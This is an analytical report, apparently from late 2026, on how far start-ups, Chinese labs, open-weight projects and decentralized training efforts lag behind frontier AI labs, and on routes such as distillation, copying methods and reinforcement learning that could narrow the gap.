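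Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published in November, describes a new model with 17 billion active parameters. The model scored 31, ahead of Mistral's Large 4 at 26 and one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In a test of writing fast low-level code for AI chips, a skill that AI research needs, it solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63 for GPT-6 Astra. It did much worse on scientific work at the command line, scoring 5.7% on Terminal Bench Science.

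With less than four months of practice, the team therefore moved from the middle of the open-weight field to near the level of one of its stronger models. Compute may have contributed, because the company attributes the gains partly to a large reinforcement learning run, whose size it has not published. But Inkling 2 Small still trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 34 points, so a better recipe has not brought it near the frontier.

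The loss of senior staff is harder to assess. Zoph and Metz left six months before Inkling's release, at a stage when a company planning its first large run could least spare them. But Thinking Machines made its fastest progress after they left. Reflection was hiring quickly throughout, and its first model was also far behind. The departures may have delayed Inkling or made it weaker, but as a first model it would probably have trailed anyway.

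Both companies say they had goals other than the top score. Thinking Machines says that Inkling is not the strongest model available and recommends it as a base for customers to adapt. Reflection emphasises the cost of a finished task. These goals help explain some strengths, such as Inkling's audio abilities, but a company with a weaker model also has a reason to stress its other qualities. Nvidia's announcement mentions Thinking Machines' training of frontier models, so the company was still pursuing them.

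Lack of experience and lack of compute for experiments remain the hardest explanations to tell apart, because a team gains experience by running experiments. The gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests that Thinking Machines still had things to learn at a scale its compute allowed. The gap with Anthropic and OpenAI could come from either cause, because those companies have both more years of practice and more chips.

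### Betting on a different approach

Three other start-ups hope that new technical approaches will need less of what the leading labs own. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in late 2025 and raised $1.1 billion to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data. He has arranged to use a large cluster of Vera Rubin chips at Google Cloud. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. His AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion to develop world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years and founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to automate the cycle of experiments in machine-learning research. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and supplies its computers. According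 to FutureSearch, Ineffable and AMI Labs had released no models by October 2026.

Past breakthroughs give these founders some reason for confidence. Sutskever and two colleagues trained AlexNet, the image classifier that started the deep learning boom in 2012, on two graphics processors. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, reported training its models on eight. A small team is unlikely to make up for a tenfold compute gap with the same small improvements as everyone else, but a new way of learning could do it at once. It would also make much of what the leaders have accumulated less valuable, including their cleaned text and years of experience with language models. And because the leaders have customers who depend on their current products, they might be slow to move their chips to an unproven idea.

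This argument explains how a small team could make a discovery, but it is weaker on how the team could keep its advantage. Google's researchers invented the Transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. Once a leading lab copied a start-up's new method, the start-up would fall behind again. The new approaches may not save compute either. AlphaZero needed no human games, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate its self-play games. Discovery Loop's automated experiments would need chips too.

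A start-up would have a convincing result if its model matched those of the leading labs on a broad set of new tests, using a tenth of their compute, including compute for experiments. The advantage would also have to hold as it trained larger models. Ineffable would provide strong evidence if its system learned mathematics or programming without human examples and outperformed the best language models. AMI Labs' progress might not appear on language benchmarks, so tests of planning in the physical world would be more informative.

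Magic's September 2026 update is the closest to such a result so far, although Magic is trying to improve pretraining rather than replace it. The company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for around $500,000. A run ten times larger then predicted text better than any open base model. If Magic's recipe were also ten times as efficient as the leaders' own, it would make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

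But Magic compared its models with open-weight ones, and the leading labs' unpublished recipes may be several times more efficient. Magic's larger run took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so its recipe has not been shown to work at 10^26 FLOP. Magic also measured only text prediction, and Kaplan's figures for Claude and OpenAI models showed that models that predict text equally well can differ widely in ability. Even so, the result weakens the claim that only a lab with a huge cluster can find large improvements in efficiency.

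### When they might reach the frontier

FutureSearch has forecast when each of the six companies will first have a frontier model, using a strict test. A company that releases models must enter the top five on a recognised index. For a company that doesn't, news reporting and independent experts must credibly establish that it has a model of that class.

| | Median date | 80% range | Median compute, end of 2028 |
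|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 GW |
| Reflection | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 GW |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 GW |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 GW |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 GW |

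These dates are FutureSearch's judgements. It collected public information on each company's money, chips, staff and models, wrote out its reasons, and adjusted the estimates after comparing the companies. It moved the dates for Thinking Machines significantly later because it thinks that followers in general face immense obstacles. The forecasts therefore already reflect its belief that the leaders are very hard to catch, so they aren't separate evidence for it.

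The median dates for the first three companies are only nine months apart, while each range covers more than a decade, so their order means little. SSI comes first partly because of its money and its Nvidia agreement, but it also faces a different test from the other two, which have to climb a public ranking. Thinking Machines has the latest median of the three, although it is expected to have by far the most compute.

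FutureSearch's record on these companies is short. It predicted that Reflection would most likely release its flagship model in January 2027. The model, Beam, came out in October 2026, at the early edge of FutureSearch's 80% range. FutureSearch also gave Reflection an 11% chance of leading the open-weight ranking before 2028, then lowered this to 8% on a newer version of the index.

A date in the 2030s is also compatible with a fairly short lag. Inkling was less than a year behind on two well-known tests, but a team that stays a year behind never enters the top five. The index ranks individual models, so two or three companies with several strong models can fill all five places. For a supervisor worried about one dangerous capability, the lag matters more than FutureSearch's dates.

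The hardware due in 2027 should provide better evidence than any of these forecasts. If Thinking Machines receives its gigawatt, it will have about as much compute as OpenAI had in 2025, while the leaders will have several times more. That difference alone should put its models a few months behind. If they are a year or more behind, the team probably lacks know-how that the leaders have.

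## DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu: competing with a tenth of the compute

DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad) have for years built strong models with roughly a tenth of the compute that the leading American labs use. These Chinese companies did not split off from a leading lab, so their researchers lack a departing team's inside knowledge. But their chip shortage has lasted, because American export controls limit what they can buy and Chinese chipmakers are behind. Anthropic escaped a similar shortage within a few years by raising money and signing contracts with Google and Amazon. A team that a forced merger had cut off from the chip market would be more like the Chinese companies than like Anthropic.

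### The compute gap

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spend on compute. Epoch AI compared their figures with press reports about Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
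| Total, at a yearly rate | $6.8 billion | about $240 million | about $384 million |

At these rates, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. On research compute alone, it spent 22 times as much as MiniMax, 11 times as much as Z.ai, and about seven times as much as the two combined. The yearly rates are rough because they assume spending stayed level. Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave a slightly higher total for 2025.

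According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all of its research compute from cloud companies, and Z.ai rents most of its research compute. Some Chinese developers are also turning to domestic chips. Epoch AI (2026) found a job advertisement in which Z.ai said it had trained an image generator entirely on such chips, though training a frontier language model would be a harder test.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, did the most to persuade people that skill could make up for missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $9 million at the prices used earlier. Its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as much, 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training. If post-training took a lot, the gap was wider. The R1 figure excludes the experiments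 that led to the model, and Epoch AI thinks that many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated.

### How far behind the models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag for each open-weight model runs from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time. R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

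The strongest open-weight model is now Kimi K3.1 Pro, also from Moonshot. It scored 337 on the index, compared with 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. No open-weight model had passed it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release, although Amazon owns far more AI chips than any of these Chinese companies.

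Three months is much less than the nine months the lag formula gave for a tenfold compute gap, but Moonshot isn't in Epoch AI's spending comparison, so its gap may not be tenfold. Z.ai, whose spending we do know, is further behind. Its GLM-5.3 was 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was level with GLM-5.3, but it is one of DeepSeek's faster, cheaper models, not a flagship.

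The result also depends on the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scores the model at 55 on the older version of the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader. On the version that replaced it days later, the model trailed by 12 points. Artificial Analysis had moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and had added harder science tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, but only 34% on scientific work at the command line, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. The three-month figure is therefore an average of near parity in some kinds of programming and a much longer lag in science.

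*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how misleading a single index can be. On the Intelligence Index, the lag of open-weight models had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months for the whole period. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was still three months behind by Raschka's measure.

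All these figures are for publicly available models. If the leading labs have stronger private models, the Chinese companies are further behind than these figures indicate.

### What would close the gap

Chinese companies can try the three routes that Epoch AI considers, which are inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and distilling the leaders' models. If a follower has 1/G of the leader's compute, the ratio of their effective compute is

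$$\frac{E_{\text{follower}}}{E_{\text{leader}}} = \frac{1}{G} \times \frac{A_{\text{follower}}}{A_{\text{leader}}}$$

where A is again the efficiency of each lab's methods. A route helps only if it raises the follower's efficiency more than the leader's. With G = 10, a discovery that triples the follower's efficiency and only doubles the leader's cuts the gap to 6.7.

### Why experiments take most of the compute

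Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a new method will work, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Small trials take little compute, but their results may not hold in a large run, so labs test a promising idea in progressively larger runs to see whether its advantage lasts. Most ideas fail at some stage. Labs then test the remaining ideas together, because two improvements may fix the same weakness and add little to each other.

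The compute used for trial runs adds up quickly. Suppose a lab tries 200 ideas in runs 1% as large as its planned final run, repeats 30 of them at 10% of that size, and trains two full-size models that it never releases. These trials use 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 times as much compute as the final run, so the final run accounts for an eighth of the total. With a tenth of the compute, the lab could keep the trials the same size and test 20 ideas instead of 200. Or it could test all 200 at a tenth of the size and learn less about how they would behave in a large run.

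In practice, Z.ai spends close to an eighth. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending on research compute to the models it released about three months later. They then estimated the cost of those models' final runs, allowing for a range of chip prices and utilization rates. Multiplying out their shares gives these amounts.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute in a year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
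| Final training runs | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Experiments and other research | about $4.5 billion | about $109 million | about $189 million |

OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but about 41 times as much on everything else. Compared with Z.ai, it spent about 18 and 24 times as much, respectively. The chip shortage is therefore worse for experiments than a comparison of finished models suggests, although the estimates have wide error bars.

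In these figures, only MiniMax's larger share of research compute for final runs suggests that followers can skip experiments by learning from the leaders, and much of that share comes from its Hailuo video models. Excluding those models' final runs lowers the share to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. This is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind the video models. Both companies could read published papers and study the leaders' products, yet both spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs.

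Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built the need for experiments into a mathematical model. If X is experiment compute, they assume that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} X^{\lambda}$$

Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. When X grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. If a lab's experiment compute grows half as fast, its methods eventually improve half as fast.

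They used the model to forecast the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In the model, when compute growth slows, growth in the time horizon slows in the same proportion. Based on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, they forecast that agents will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend had continued.

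The same equations imply that a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would repeat the leader's history with a delay, if its compute grew as fast as the leader's and it learned nothing from anyone else. The delay is the time compute takes to grow tenfold. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute grew about as fast as the time horizon, or roughly 3.3-fold a year, so the lab would be almost two years behind. The best Chinese models are three to five months behind. Even if tests overstate how good those models are, Chinese companies must be getting a great deal from outside their own experiments.

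If a lab's compute doesn't grow, its methods keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. A departing team with a fixed stock of chips and no outside help would face this slowdown.

The model leaves out researchers, so it can't represent a team with exceptional skill. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add a term for labour, which makes slower compute growth matter less if labour keeps growing. They tested only the model's assumed link between training compute and capability. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods stay the same and size varies, the time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports that link, but it doesn't show that experiment compute drives better methods. Barnett's catalogue of pretraining innovations suggests that this second link may be weaker than the model assumes, since he expected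 that caps on compute alone would not dramatically slow such innovation.

### Inventing better methods

DeepSeek has made important inventions. Its multi-head latent attention stores a compressed record of the earlier text, so the model needs less memory while it runs. Its group relative policy optimisation simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the second large network that earlier methods usually needed to estimate how good each attempt at a problem was. Instead, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

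A shortage of chips may even encourage this kind of work. Epoch AI points out that a lab with less compute has more to gain from a risky idea that saves compute, and loses less if the idea fails because its training runs are smaller. Leading labs may prefer training methods they already trust.

But the leaders can run many more experiments, and they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The largest advances in language models also came from companies with plenty of compute. Google invented the Transformer, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model. These companies may not have needed all their compute for these discoveries, but labs with less compute have no comparable list of breakthroughs.

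Chinese companies also give much of their advantage away. DeepSeek published both of its methods, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use them too. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to original work on the model's architecture and training, including a new optimiser and a form of attention that needs less compute. Even if that work explains all of the improvement, Moonshot has since released the weights of K3.1 Pro, so anyone can examine its architecture. A departing team that wanted to keep an advantage in methods would have to be more secretive.

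### Copying the leaders' methods

Followers can copy a system with surprisingly little information about how it was built. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built its own version in about seven months. The team knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. By Epoch AI's estimates, the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind and scored 80.3 on a measure of accuracy, close to AlphaFold 2's 90.2.

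Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies released their own within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. DeepSeek's R1 was one of them, and much of its success came from timing. OpenAI had just shown that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, and DeepSeek could get most of that improvement at once. A follower can't count on a new method that effective appearing every year.

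Leading labs also copy each other. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning capability within about two weeks of its announcement. This is hearsay, but a lab with spare chips could well be quicker than one that has to stop another project first.

Economists have found that companies benefit moderately from their rivals' research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other companies working on similar technology increase their research by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. The estimate measures market value rather than model quality, but it gives no reason to think the benefit is large enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

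### Distillation

Distillation does more than invention or copying to help a poorer lab catch up, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In the original technique, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. In the looser sense now common, a developer collects a stronger model's worked answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

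DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family using about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
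| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled models' MATH scores hardly fall until the model is very small. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter model is nine points behind R1, and the smallest scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. R1 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, so it has much more room to store facts than its active parameter count suggests. Distillation seems to transfer problem-solving methods more easily than broad knowledge.

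The saving in compute therefore depends on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score severalfold, and for a given MATH score a hundredfold or more. Two other cases give a rough idea of the saving across many tasks. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first comparison is in tokens and the second in parameters, so neither converts directly into compute. Epoch AI based its guess of a severalfold saving on this patchy evidence.

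The lag of Chinese models fits this guess. At the same growth rates that equate a tenfold compute gap with a nine-month lag, a lag of three to five months corresponds to a roughly two- to fourfold gap in effective compute. Copied methods, or tests that overstate the abilities of Chinese models, could also explain some of the difference.

Training data for distillation is cheap if the leading lab will sell it. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and said MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges. At about 10,000 tokens each, even 10 million exchanges would come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used for its small models. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens, so 100 billion tokens would cost at most $4 million. By comparison, MiniMax spent about $109 million in a year on research compute other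 than final training runs.

A distilled model may do well on familiar benchmarks and worse elsewhere. Distillation also doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a poorer lab still has to build training environments and pay for the compute. For example, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built that model on the same base model as Kimi K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) cites independent tests in which the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 13% to 67%, but the score on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, rose only from 23% to 25%.

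### If the leaders kept their best models private

In the autumn of 2026, American labs and security agencies did more to prevent distillation. Chinese companies then released no flagship models for about two months, which some observers took as proof that the companies had depended on American models. 佘 argues that these observers were wrong, because Moonshot still improved its model with Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the new defences.

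Neither side has much evidence. Two months is a short time between flagship models, and the companies may have been quiet for other reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro also uses a base model that Moonshot finished before the restrictions tightened, and any outputs the company had already collected would still have been useful. Above all, the American labs made distillation harder but went on selling access to their best public models.

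A consolidated entity could cut off distillation completely by keeping its strongest models internal or offering them only to a few customers whose use it monitors. A departing team could then not distil the models it was trying to match, however well its members understood the methods behind them. If distillation is what reduces the effective compute gap from tenfold to about threefold, the gap would return to tenfold, and the team's lag would grow from about four months to nine even if it copied everything else. The entity could meanwhile use its private models to speed up its own research.

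Today's labs have a strong reason not to do this, because they compete for customers who pay for access to their models. A merged organisation would have no domestic rival to lose those customers to, but it would still give up revenue by withholding its best work. It might compromise by selling older models. If it waited six months before selling a model, and a departing team then needed three months to collect outputs and train on them, the team would be at least nine months behind if it relied on distillation alone.

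## Open projects: shared weights and pooled computers

Several companies publish the weights of strong models, which anyone can download and train further. Starting from one of these models would save a small departing team a great deal of compute. Some non-profits publish their data and methods as well. A few groups have trained models on computers spread across the internet, but so far those models have all been years behind the frontier.

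### What a downloaded model is worth

A team that downloads a model's published weights doesn't have to pay for the training or research behind them, because the company that published them already has. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. At the prices used earlier, that run would cost about $13 million. The research behind a model costs far more than the training run, as Z.ai's spending showed.

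The newest open models are very large. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. MiniMax says its M4 model, announced in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion, with 66 billion active. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model of Ergo's size would fill the memory of about 125 Nvidia H200 chips before it processed any text. Renting that many chips is cheap by industry standards.

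*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of what further training can add. The team works at Prime Intellect, an American start-up that rents out compute and builds open training software. They began with the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. They trained it on more than 200 billion tokens of worked examples, including many solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, and then used reinforcement learning. The project took two months on 512 H200s, including trial runs, which would cost about $1.5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

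Z.ai had also turned the same base into a finished model, so the two versions show how much the second team's training added.

| Test | Z.ai's version | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 73.9% | 81.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3% | 14.6% |

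INTELLECT-3 improved most at mathematics and programming and on MMLU-Pro. It hardly improved on the hardest science questions, although the team trained it on more science problems (29,300) than mathematics problems. Kimi K3 also improved unevenly with more reinforcement learning, gaining far more at command-line work than at research physics.

This is partly because reinforcement learning favours a model's better attempts over its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Prime Intellect's software discards such problems. If the base model lacks the knowledge to solve a problem even occasionally, the team has to supply that knowledge through worked examples or more pretraining. A bigger network would also have more room for facts, but the team can't easily enlarge the one it has downloaded.

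### How far behind the open models are

Raschka's estimate that the best open-weight model lags by about three months is the shortest of several from 2026. Epoch AI measured the lag with its capabilities index. It also tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs, and lists the result on its *Open-weight models* page. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate of the lag in cyber abilities, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later one.

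| What the measure covers | Date in 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka | December | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | September | 4.4 months |
| Cyber, British institute | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Barry | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September | about 7 months |

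The general measures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. A departing team should therefore expect to start about half a year behind in many of the skills it cares about.

A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

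*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lag moves in cycles, in which a leading lab pulls ahead with a new approach and others then work out what it did and catch up. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models took to match the first closed model halved from each era to the next. This measures how fast developers copy a known advance, and by the time they have done so, the leaders have usually improved on their first model. The cycle also depends on the leading lab releasing a model that others can study.

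### Whether reinforcement learning can close the gap

Prime Intellect argues that pretraining concentrated frontier AI in a few labs and that reinforcement learning is ending this concentration. Its main example is Ramp, a financial software company that trained a 35-billion-parameter model to find answers in spreadsheets. The model was more accurate at this task than Anthropic's Opus and ran 27% faster than the much smaller Haiku.

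Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a broader success. The company applied reinforcement learning to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash to improve its work in finance, law and consulting. On the company's own set of office tasks, the result scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5, at $0.13 a task against $6.96. But the extra training added an average of only 4.1 points across six benchmarks, so most of the ability came from the original model.

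These are narrow tasks, and both companies sell products based on this kind of training. Kaplan's figures are better evidence for the claim, because o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with almost the same pretraining loss. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's version. So good post-training can add far more than that gap, and researchers from a leading lab would know their old employer's post-training methods.

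Departing researchers would still need chips for reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect used 480, of which 352 only generated attempts and the other 128 updated the model. The system handled 4,096 attempts about every 25 minutes. At that rate, the 30 million attempts that Thinking Machines used for Inkling would take about four months and cost around $3 million. Inkling has more than three times as many active parameters as Prime Intellect's model, so the same work on a model of Inkling's size would cost more, but a well-funded small team could afford it.

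The companies that publish open models work on a much larger scale. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for M4 on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, about 20 times the number Prime Intellect used. But M4 is still well behind the best closed models at long programming tasks. *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's technical report, gives M4 a score of 44.0 on the SWE-Marathon test, against 73.3 for a closed competitor. On FrontierCode 2.0, M4 scored 33.0, against 48.8 for Claude Fable 5.2. In the same report, M4 beat every other open-weight model on 27 of 30 tests.

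A team also needs training environments, which supply the tasks and automatic graders for reinforcement learning. To teach INTELLECT-3 to fix software, Prime Intellect prepared more than 20,000 images containing real software projects, each with the tools to run its tests. For programming problems, it ran over 4,000 isolated test programs at once. Much of this material is public, so a departing team could reuse it. The leading labs keep their environments private, so the team would have to rebuild those from memory.

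INTELLECT-3 was still improving when its training stopped. Senghaas and colleagues take this as a sign that more compute would bring further gains, but those gains would be available only to a team that can get more compute. Reinforcement learning on an open model can probably let a small team match the leaders on a few chosen tasks. A team with excellent post-training knowledge might also do better overall than the company that released the base model it started from. To match the frontier overall, it would have to do much better than MiniMax did with 10,000 chips.

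### If companies stopped publishing weights

This route depends on companies that publish weights for their own reasons and sometimes change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after the success of DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax had promised to publish the weights of M4 but had not done so by 4 December 2026.

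Companies can also publish a weaker model and sell a stronger one. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, which scored nine points higher on the Epoch AI index.

Governments could also close this route. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

Nobody can take back weights that people have already downloaded, so a departing team would keep its base model. But if the last release was three months behind the frontier, it would be fifteen months behind a year later, except for any improvements the team had made. The team would then have to pretrain a new base and pay for the experiments needed to develop it, which would put it in much the same position as Thinking Machines.

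A forced merger could make this more likely. It might include Amazon or pressure other American companies to stop publishing. Chinese companies would be outside its reach, but if the merged entity prevented distillation by keeping its best models private, Chinese models would probably fall further behind, and so would any team that built on them.

### Non-profits and public supercomputers

EleutherAI was the first well-known group to try to build large language models outside the big companies. It began in 2020, when volunteers on Discord set out to reproduce GPT-3. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The volunteers had the skill to train a large model, but they relied on the cloud company CoreWeave for the chips.

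The strongest recent example is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released in late 2025. The largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens of text. By the usual formula, that took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly an eightieth of 10^26. Epoch AI notes a sixfold saving in training tokens relative to open models of the same size, but those models were themselves well below the frontier.

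Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data and code as well as its weights, and the data and code may be more useful to a departing team than the model itself. Researchers who had left their old lab's data behind could start with Ai2's and improve it using what they remember. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

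Governments can also provide compute. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. A departing team would need a government willing to lend it machines on that scale, probably for years.

### How to train a model over the internet

In a data centre, many groups of chips train copies of the same model on different text. After every batch, they exchange their proposed changes to the weights and average them, which requires an extremely fast network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years.

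The solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. Each participant held a full copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. Its software then calculated the change in each weight, sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, each rounded to two bits, and saved the remainder to add to the next round. This reduced the data sent by a factor of more than 146.

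Anyone could join the run, so the organisers also had to guard against faulty or dishonest work. A validator tested whether each participant's changes improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text, and ranked the participants by the results. The system then averaged the best contributions, and everyone began the next round from the same model.

Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. Training for INTELLECT-1, a 2024 Prime Intellect model a seventh the size, reached about 82%.

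Idle time is only part of the cost. When participants train separately, their copies drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Moving from one participant to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same loss applies to each further eightfold increase, the compute needed with N participants grows by a factor of

$$1.5^{\log_8 N} \approx N^{0.195}$$

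This gives a factor of 1.8 for 20 participants and about 6 for 10,000. The estimate for 10,000 extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and the newer method behind Covenant-72B may lose less.

An alternative is to split the model itself, so that each computer holds only some of its layers. Then even consumer graphics cards can take part. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributing computers, most with consumer cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days.

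| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Computers | Up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | Up to 20 at once, each with at least 8 B200s | 330 |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
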